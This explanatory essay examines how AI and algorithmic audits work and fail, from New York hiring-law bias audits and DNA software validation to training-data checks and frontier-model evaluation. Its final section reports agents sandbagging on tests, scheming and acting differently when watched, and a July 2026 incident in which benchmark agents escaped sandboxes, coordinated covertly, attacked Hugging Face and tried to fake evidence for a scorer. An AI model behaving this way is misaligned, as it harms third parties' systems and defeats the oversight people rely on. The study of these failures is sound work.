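The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the group's impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors do the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex.

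American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and New York's Local Law 144 does not adopt it or any other pass mark. The law penalises employers for failing to publish the audit's results, but not for the results themselves. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could therefore comply by publishing the figure, though it might still be breaking other discrimination laws.

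The audit leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and auditors may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. They do not have to test whether the people the tool selects are good at the job, or examine its training data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

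Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cutoff. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the score that half of all applicants exceed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues warned in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect, that comparing groups at the median could miss such differences. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that later produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

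### Pooled, invented and missing data

An auditor may combine data from different jobs, and from different employers that use the same tool. The combined figure can hide a gap that exists in every job, as in this invented example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 14 of 70 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
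| Both jobs pooled | 54 of 120 (45%) | 48 of 110 (43.6%) | 0.97 |

In each job, the tool selects women at three-quarters of the rate for men. The gap almost disappears in the pooled figures because most of the women applied for job A, where the tool selects most people, and most of the men applied for job B, where it rejects most people. Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. If the tool selected men and women at the same rate within each job, but a larger share of women than men applied for job B, the pooled ratio would fall below 1.

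Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. Employers and vendors had published them in 44 reports, three-quarters of which used records of real applicants. Even in those reports, readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and the rules allow an audit to use none of that employer's data. Some employers' reports appeared to repeat results from the same analysis.

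When real records are scarce, an auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. At least one audit gave made-up applicants scores from a random-number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules by the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers, which random scores cannot show.

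Missing information causes more widespread trouble. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for more people than they had it for. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, and 20 further applicants did not state their sex. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *m*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

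*m* / (*n* + *x*) and (*m* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

If all 20 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would drop to 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

By this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. As published, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. However, each audit reports many ratios, some for very small groups, so chance may explain some of the low ones.

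### Employers who decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could therefore use identical software and have different legal duties. A company that says its managers treat the score as a minor factor needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

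Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for evidence of compliance by 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers call the rest "null compliance", because an employer without a report might be breaking the law, have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or not use such a tool.

Published audits may overrepresent favorable results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law never applied to its tool, because publishing the result could help applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more.

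New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the Department's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Department had checked 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of these never reached the Department.

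The Comptroller's review checked the regulator's work, and the Department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. But the review covered only employers that had published an audit, so it could not show how many others should have published one.

### Claims that go beyond the audit

Some companies claimed more for their audits than the figures could support. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. An audit that used only test data marked every result green, meaning "clear".

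Researchers call it audit washing when a weak or narrow audit gives a system credibility it does not deserve. This can happen unintentionally. For example, a job seeker who reads that a tool has had a bias audit may reasonably assume that it passed, even though the law sets no passing score.

Audit washing can have more serious effects in a criminal court. American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to compare DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if they had not. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said in 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

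A laboratory must test DNA analysis software before using it in casework. ASB 018, a 2020 standard from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' standards board, sets out what the tests should involve. Its supporting documents explain that a laboratory should find out which kinds of sample the software works well on and use it only on those. Federal courts have excluded DNA results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

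Jin and colleagues examined the five test reports they found in a public repository, which came from four laboratories and ran to more than 280 pages. They concluded that all five could pass as compliant with ASB 018. Yet none of the laboratories had used the failures it observed to rule out any kind of sample.

Part of the trouble was that some tests left out the analyst's estimates. An analyst must enter the number of people who contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can change the result. Two of the laboratories tested how well the software identified contributors by giving it the true number, which analysts don't know in real cases. When New York's laboratory had its users estimate the number, they guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. ASB 018 requires laboratories to evaluate such inputs and, separately, to evaluate accuracy, so a laboratory can comply without measuring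 how the analyst's mistakes affect accuracy.

The criteria were also weak. The standard defines validation partly in terms of "predetermined specifications", but does not require a laboratory to write any. It requires laboratories only to "address" accuracy. Maryland's laboratory found that the software missed up to 16% of true contributors and concluded that it had performed as expected. An earlier New York report used the phrase "not a failure of STRmix" to describe results that wrongly linked people to a sample.

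These reports are audits only in a loose sense, because the laboratories were testing software they wanted to use. The developer also seems to have done some of the work, since Colorado's report opens with a memo saying that the developer had supplied the summary and data files.

Jin and colleagues chose the most permissive reading of each requirement, so their findings show what the standard allows rather than how a strict inspector would apply it. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's is presented as following it. Five reports are a small sample when 91 American laboratories use STRmix, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving such evidence. But the team's main criticism concerns the wording of the standard, which anyone can check. In one federal case, the court treated compliance with the relevant standards, including the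 board's, as a reason to admit the software's results.

### Testing the model when the claim is about the system

A model is only one part of most AI systems, as the analyst's role in DNA testing illustrates. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for work on audits that examine how models interact with other software, their users and their surroundings. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58.

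The 58 documents assessed 33 different qualities in total, with an average of seven each and a maximum of 18. Technical performance appeared in 69% of them and transparency in 57%. Far fewer assessed qualities specific to how a system's parts are joined. About 10% assessed whether the connections between parts worked properly, and 7% assessed whether anyone had clear authority over the system's decisions.

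Davis and colleagues selected these documents because they dealt with whole systems, but many still treated the model's performance as the performance of the whole system. For example, DeGrave and colleagues said they were auditing AI systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but they measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of real melanomas that it flags).

Suppose a model flags 90% of melanomas. At one clinic, doctors act on 80% of those correct warnings and find no other melanomas themselves, so the clinic catches 72% (0.9 × 0.8). At another, doctors act on every correct warning and also spot half of the melanomas the model missed, so the clinic catches 95% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). The model's sensitivity is the same in both clinics, so it wouldn't help a patient choose between them.

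Aerospace auditors have long tested for faults in the system as a whole. Davis and colleagues note that this did not prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They attribute the crashes mainly to failures of integration. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors.

The review tells us more about what researchers propose than about what auditors do, because almost two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues did not judge whether each audit achieved its aim, and they ended their search in November 2024. Only 29% of the documents covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems. Hospitals and employers increasingly build their tools on such models, often without being able to inspect their inner workings, so it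 is more important to audit the companies that develop those models.

### When a test does not measure what it claims to

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) explains two kinds of evidence for this. Content validity is whether the test covers the full range of the subject, and criterion validity is whether its scores agree with an outside measure, such as performance in real use. As a test of fair hiring, the New York audit has poor content validity because it omits age and disability. To check its criterion validity, someone would have to compare the ratios with what happened to applicants by the end of the hiring process.

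Similar doubts apply to the benchmarks that developers use to test AI models. Caban cites an analysis of almost 195,000 benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight. He also cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

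An auditor can check a benchmark by editing its questions. Rewording a question should barely affect a model's score, but on many benchmarks, changing what the question is about should affect it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this with five safety benchmarks and two small models, and sorted the problems they found in their own audit software into five kinds.

On two benchmarks, one type of edit never reached the model because the program wrote it where the scoring code did not read it. The unchanged scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the benchmarks were stable. In another test, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of the model's responses and marked the rest wrong, so the score depended partly on the program's ability to find the answer.

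Scoring could also depart from the benchmark's own rules. In a benchmark about prejudice, a simple scoring program would count the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while fixing an earlier fault, and noticed it only when they inspected the raw output. A different mistake affected the uncertainty estimates. Sampling the original and edited questions separately loses the link between each question and its edited version, which makes the results look less certain than they are.

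The last problem is interpretation. The BBQ benchmark tests whether a model treats social groups alike, so a fair model should behave the same way when the question switches from one group to another. A measure that gives benchmarks higher scores when the model's behavior changes would wrongly give BBQ a lower score, even if every calculation were correct.

All five problems can be invisible in the published figures, so a regulator who receives only those figures cannot rule them out. How common they are is unknown. Li and colleagues describe their work as a single case study and do not claim that it applies to other audits. They counted no result from their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed, but none could have been, because two of the six required checks were still only proposals.

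### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act will require assessments of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. A law that came into force in July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so there are no compulsory European assessments yet to compare with New York's audits.

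Davis and colleagues complain that the Act offers little guidance on where in a system to audit, who should do it or what to evaluate. They add that a company modifying someone else's model cannot easily tell when its changes are large enough to create legal duties of its own. More detailed standards could settle these points before the deadlines. Their wording would matter a great deal, because a European assessor told only to "address" accuracy would have as much freedom as the DNA laboratories had.

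### The case for narrow audits

The New York audit measures little, but its defenders can argue that this makes it workable. If every auditor calculates the same ratio, outsiders can compare tools and employers, which they could not do if each auditor chose seven of the 33 qualities that Davis and colleagues list. The calculation needs only a record of applicants and outcomes, so it should cost far less than an investigation of how a company hires. It is also easier for a regulator to spot a missing required figure than to judge whether a laboratory has "considered" a source of error.

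The research on Local Law 144 partly supports this. Gerchick and colleagues could estimate the effect of missing data only because the law requires auditors to publish the number of applicants they left out. The Comptroller's staff could recheck the city's work because the rules specify what each report must contain.

In practice, the audits were less comparable than the rules intended. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups to include when choosing the highest rate. The law was also hard to enforce because employers could freely decide that it did not apply to them.

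Auditors can build on a narrow first standard. Wright and colleagues observe that the law created a market for algorithm auditors and gave them somewhere to try out methods. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by a group that has published audits under the law, adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required statistics.

This kind of progress depends on continued pressure. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13, although the law requires a new audit every year. They recommend that future laws cover more groups, require employers to keep old reports online, and have the enforcing agency publish them all in one place. A city could adopt these changes and still use the impact ratio.

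Pooled figures could still hide a gap even if audits were better published. To reveal it, auditors would have to report each job separately, but a single job may attract too few applicants to tell bias from chance. In the invented example, the tool selected 6 of 40 women for job B. If it had selected 8, it would have treated men and women equally.

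## Where should checks sit in a data pipeline?

Benchmarks and bias audits test a model after its developers have built it, but many faults begin in the data. Data passes through six stages. Developers collect it, filter out what they don't want, and label some of the rest, such as by marking which borrowers repaid their loans. They may add synthetic data, which another AI model has generated. Then they train the model. Once people use it, its output and decisions feed into the data for later versions.

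At each stage a computer can check some things in minutes, while others can shift without causing any of those checks to fail.

| Stage | Cheap to check | Can shift unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | File format, dead links, licence field | Who is represented, who owns the material |
| Filtering | Duplicates, missing values, amount removed | Whose material the filter removes |
| Labelling | Whether every item has a label | What the label means |
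| Synthetic data | Format, banned words | How much is machine-made, what the generating model passed on |
| Training | Whether inputs resemble earlier ones | Whether inputs still predict the same outcome |
| Feedback from use | Volume of new data | The model's own influence on that data |

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documenting their data as optional, and that no standard measures of dataset quality exist. An auditor who arrives after training may have to rely mostly on the checks that take the least effort.

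### Collection and filtering

LAION-5B, released in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION, is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Before releasing it, LAION applied what it called "rigorous filters" against illegal content (LAION, 2023).

In December 2023, Stanford's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list included hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. The researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases kept by child-protection organisations, so they did not have to view the abuse (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They also used automated classifiers and searches for similar images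 to find new candidates, many of which outside organisations confirmed. They examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, which they thought was probably a significant undercount (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023).

LAION withdrew the dataset at once. 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had known such material might get in and had discussed the possibility in public chats. LAION (2024) then compared the whole list with about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, as well as Stanford's own, and removed 2,236 links. It called this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead.

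The Stanford team's "undercount" and LAION's "upper bound" can both be right, because LAION's bound covers only the images that its partners already knew about. Matching fingerprints cannot find an image that nobody has reported. LAION itself concluded that filters alone were not reliable enough.

A random sample, the usual method in auditing, would have been almost useless here. Even if all 2,236 links had worked, an auditor who opened a million links at random would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding even one. The Stanford team found them because it knew what to look for. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel commended LAION's improvements. But cleaning the list did not change the models that developers had already trained on the old one, which is a strong reason to check for illegal material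 before training.

Filters can also change who is represented in a dataset, depending on the cutoffs people choose. LAION kept an image only if an AI model scored its caption as a close enough match. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, calculated that raising one cutoff by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs of images and captions, or 16% of the dataset.

Jesse Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined what was removed from C4, a large collection of web text, by a filter that deleted any page containing a banned word. The filter removed 42% of the documents they classed as African American English and 6% of those they classed as White American English. They used software to guess the dialect, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too large to dismiss. A developer who recorded only the total amount removed would not have noticed this gap.

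### Licences and the origin of data

Developers share many datasets and models on the website Hugging Face, where each has a field for its licence (the terms on which others may use it). Checking that someone has filled in the field is trivial, but checking whether the entry is right can take days.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators' own terms. On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the licences were unspecified. The researchers cut that share to 30% by searching papers and code repositories, so creators had often stated terms that nobody had copied to the hosting site. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, often a more permissive one.

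A team at Queen's University in Canada has since traced licences from datasets to models and on to the applications that use them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Permissive licences allow almost any use but require anyone who passes on the data to include the licence's text. A second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that 96.5% of the datasets it examined with permissive labels lacked this text.

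*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), the team's largest study of complete chains, covered 232,270. In 62.3%, at least one item had no declared licence. Where all three items had one, permissive terms survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but each category of more demanding terms survived less than 7% of the time. One popular language model, for example, used by more than 1,600 applications, has a permissive licence although nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

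These audits compare labels rather than legal rights, and a court might decide that training on a restricted dataset needs no permission. Permissive terms may also appear to be preserved only because most developers choose a permissive licence anyway. Only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so outsiders cannot follow the chain for most models.

The origin of data can matter even when its content is harmless. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. In a lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic over pirated books, a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, as Jewitt and colleagues recount.

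A pirated book contains the same words as a purchased one, so an auditor could not tell them apart by reading the text. The auditor would need a record of where each item came from, on what terms, and what people have done to it since. A developer can write this down with little effort at collection, but after several rounds of copying and repackaging, someone else may have to reconstruct it through the kind of detective work that Mahari and colleagues did.

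### What a label means

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label in its training data is correct. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for how ill they would be. But Black patients' care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

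The cost figures were accurate and the model predicted them well. The problem was that the label lacked construct validity, which the researchers found by comparing the model's scores with a separate measure of health, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient had.

A label's meaning can also change over time. The hospital in the earlier example stopped counting infections that family doctors treated. A model trained on its records would learn that operations had become safer, and nothing in the "infection" column would show that the definition had changed. To catch this, a developer could mix a fixed set of old cases into each year's new ones and have staff label them all without knowing which were old. If staff labeled the old cases differently than before, the standard would have changed.

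### Synthetic data and inherited traits

As people publish more machine-made text, developers who collect data from the web gather more of it, whether or not they want to. They can run software that tries to detect it, but the detector's accuracy may change too. Suppose it catches 80% of machine-made text and wrongly flags 5% of human writing. If 20% of a collection is machine-made, the detector flags

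0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%.

Two years later, AI models write more like people and the detector catches only 40% of their text. By then 40% of the collection is machine-made, and the detector flags

0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 19%.

The machine-made share has doubled, while the reading has fallen slightly.

The share of AI-generated text matters because models can get worse when each is trained on the output of earlier ones, an effect called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that rare kinds of content disappeared first and that the text eventually became nonsense. In later experiments, models deteriorated much less when developers kept the original human data alongside the synthetic data. A record of which text predates widespread AI writing is therefore useful.

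Synthetic data can also carry traits of the model that generated it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, trained "student" models on data from a "teacher" model with a trait such as a fondness for owls. The data consisted only of numbers, and the researchers had removed every reference to the trait. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up harmful tendencies in the same way.

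*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that inheriting a trait differs from model collapse because the student's performance need not suffer. A test of general ability could therefore catch collapse but miss an inherited trait.

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. It happened only when the teacher and student models shared the same base model or had closely matched ones, and the traits were mostly simple. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile and saw it disappear when training adjusted the whole model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) produced it in seven new tasks and argues that it is general. Both could be right if the effect occurs with many kinds of data but only under some kinds of training. Neither paper establishes how often it happens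 in commercial models.

Researchers have also tried to find and remove the training examples responsible. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* and found that success varied by trait and model, for no clear reason. The strongest method overall needed comparison versions of the teacher model with different traits, which an outside auditor is unlikely to have.

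An auditor who reads synthetic data and finds nothing wrong cannot rule out that a model trained on it will inherit a trait from the model that generated it. It would help to know which model generated the data and whether the two models share a base. Someone would then have to test the behaviour of both models, because a provenance record can identify the generating model without showing what is wrong with it.

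### Stable inputs and a wrong model

Lenders often check whether new applicants resemble the people whose records they used to train a model. A common measure is the population stability index. The lender divides people into groups, such as bands of income. If *eᵢ* is group *i*'s share of the people in the original data and *aᵢ* is its share now, the index is

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*).

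By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed and a value above 0.25 means a major shift. If two groups of equal size become 70% and 30% of applicants, the index is

0.2 × ln(1.4) − 0.2 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.17,

which would normally prompt a closer look.

Now suppose the two groups stay equal in size but their circumstances change. When the lender built the model, 2% of group A and 10% of group B failed to repay. Then the main industry in A's region collapses while B's recovers, and the rates swap. Each group's share is the same as before, so every term in the formula is zero and so is the index. For 500 borrowers in each group, the results are:

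| | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 60 |

The total has not changed either, so a lender that tracked only its overall default rate would also miss the problem. It would have to compare predicted and actual defaults within each group.

The index is still useful because the lender can calculate it on the day people apply, while defaults may take a year or more to appear. A large value is a good reason to investigate, but the model may have stopped working even when the value is zero. If the lender also kept a running total of the gap between predicted and actual defaults in each group, as on a cumulative-sum chart, it could notice the swap well before a yearly review.

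Epic, an American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the researchers studied, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

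Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. A different alert level would have changed how many cases it missed, but not how well it ranked patients. The study also doesn't show that the model got worse over time, since it may never have worked well in Michigan. In either case, a hospital that checked only the format of its incoming data would not have detected the model's poor performance.

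### Feedback from use

The sepsis model's inputs included doctors' actions, such as ordering drugs. A later Michigan study counted only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, and found that the model did about as well as chance. The model seems to have been partly detecting the doctors' suspicions. Comparing all its predictions with patients' outcomes would make such a model look more useful than it was.

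Acting on a model's predictions can also prevent anyone from collecting the data that would prove them wrong. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in group B because the model predicts that 10% will default. After the swap, losses in group A rise from 2% to 10%, which the lender will notice. But it has no loans to group B, so it cannot learn that B is now the safer group. If it trains the next model on its own loans, the training data will contain no new evidence about B.

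The lender could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Among 200 such borrowers in group B, it would expect about 20 defaults if the old model was right and four if the rates had swapped, a difference too large to be chance. The sample works like a back-check and costs the lender a few bad loans. A hospital could not withhold treatment from patients at random, so it would have to rely on less certain comparisons.

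### What disclosure laws let a reader verify

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. Developers must name large public datasets and list the internet domains they took the most material from, generally the top 10% by amount of content. They must also describe their use of customers' data and name any publicly released AI model that generated synthetic data for training.

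They do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources, and they give the total amount of each type of data only as one of three very broad ranges. They have to name private datasets only if those datasets are already publicly known. The Commission left these details out partly to protect trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern because a competitor could learn a lot from the exact mix.

An author can look for a big website in the list, but if a small site is missing, they cannot tell whether the developer never used it or used it but did not have to list it. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions on request but does not require them to. The EU's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether a model's training data included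 particular works.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. Developers had been required to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce this until August 2026, and older models have until August 2027. The paper also sets out 242 measures for judging a summary's quality. Readers can judge whether a summary is clear and complete from the document itself, but they need access to the data to judge whether it is correct.

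California's law, Assembly Bill 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many items they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
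- when the developer collected the data, and how it cleaned them
- whether it used synthetic data.

For labelled data, the developer must describe the types of label, but that description would not reveal whether a label called "health need" actually measured cost. The law does not require an independent audit of the summary, and it sets no penalty of its own.

Publishing a false summary would still be risky under either law, because a lawsuit or a former employee could expose it. But a reader who suspects that a summary is false has no way to test it. Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published the whole list, and neither law requires a developer to open a private dataset to someone like him.

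## What must an outside evaluator see at a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until 2026, the usual outside check on such a company was a short test of its finished model just before release.

### Testing the finished model

The testers usually work through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to the model from their own computers and read its answers. They test what the model can do and whether it misbehaves, for example by asking it to find a weakness in a piece of software. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can make it refuse such requests or delay the release. Apollo Research writes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that two years earlier it was uncertain whether this kind of testing would catch on. It has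 since become largely standard.

By the time an outside evaluator tests a model, the developer's staff may already be using it. Developers use their newest models to write code, run experiments and train other models, sometimes with permissions that no customer would get. They also run software that monitors the models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that an evaluator who only exchanges messages with the model cannot examine those permissions or that monitoring.

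The model may also behave differently during a test. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that advanced models can reliably tell tests from real use. Some models reason about how to respond, and may do badly on purpose when a test measures dangerous abilities. An AI model might do this without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which had software designed to cheat.

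Even a model that behaves the same everywhere can pass by luck. Suppose it does something harmful in one run out of every 1,000. Testers who watch 500 runs have a

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of seeing it happen at least once. If the developer then runs the model 20,000 times, it should expect about 20 harmful runs.

Apollo Research worries most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody was watching closely and its reasoning was too obscure for people to follow. The misbehaviour might be easier to spot earlier in training, before the model learns to hide it. Apollo is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely enough to justify examining models during training.

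The developer's own repairs could make the problem worse. If staff notice alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, the alarming text may disappear while the goal behind it remains. Even if each repair is sensible, after many of them clean-looking reasoning would be weak evidence that the model behaves well. This is another example of Goodhart's law. A tester who sees only the final model cannot know how many repairs were made.

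### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents have to break into a piece of software by using one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task.

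METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, later investigated with Redwood Research, another non-profit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some agents, looking for a way to cheat, found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 had joined by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July roughly 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

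Within four hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). But they believed that the scoring program would also read the record of each run to check how they had got the answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fake the evidence. OpenAI had not set up any such check. Village officials in Java, by contrast, stole less when they faced the prospect of an audit.

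A pre-release test would almost certainly have missed the danger. About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it would not have had a pre-release test. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, but with the filters against hacking switched off for the benchmark. OpenAI claims in its incident report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, an outside tester could have accurately reported that those products were well protected.

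Apollo Research's argument about scheming, published on 5 July, just before the attack, only partly fits what happened. The agents tried to deceive the scoring program, but they wrote about it openly in their reasoning, which the investigators could follow. A test of a finished model would have failed for the simpler reason that it would have examined the wrong model, outside OpenAI's internal systems and without hundreds of other agents for it to cooperate with.

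Companies other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. Charnock and colleagues list three incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and one reported case involving a Meta model.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days at the end of July. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in total. They received a copy of the messages on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

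The investigators could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data and often got it. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That limit excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

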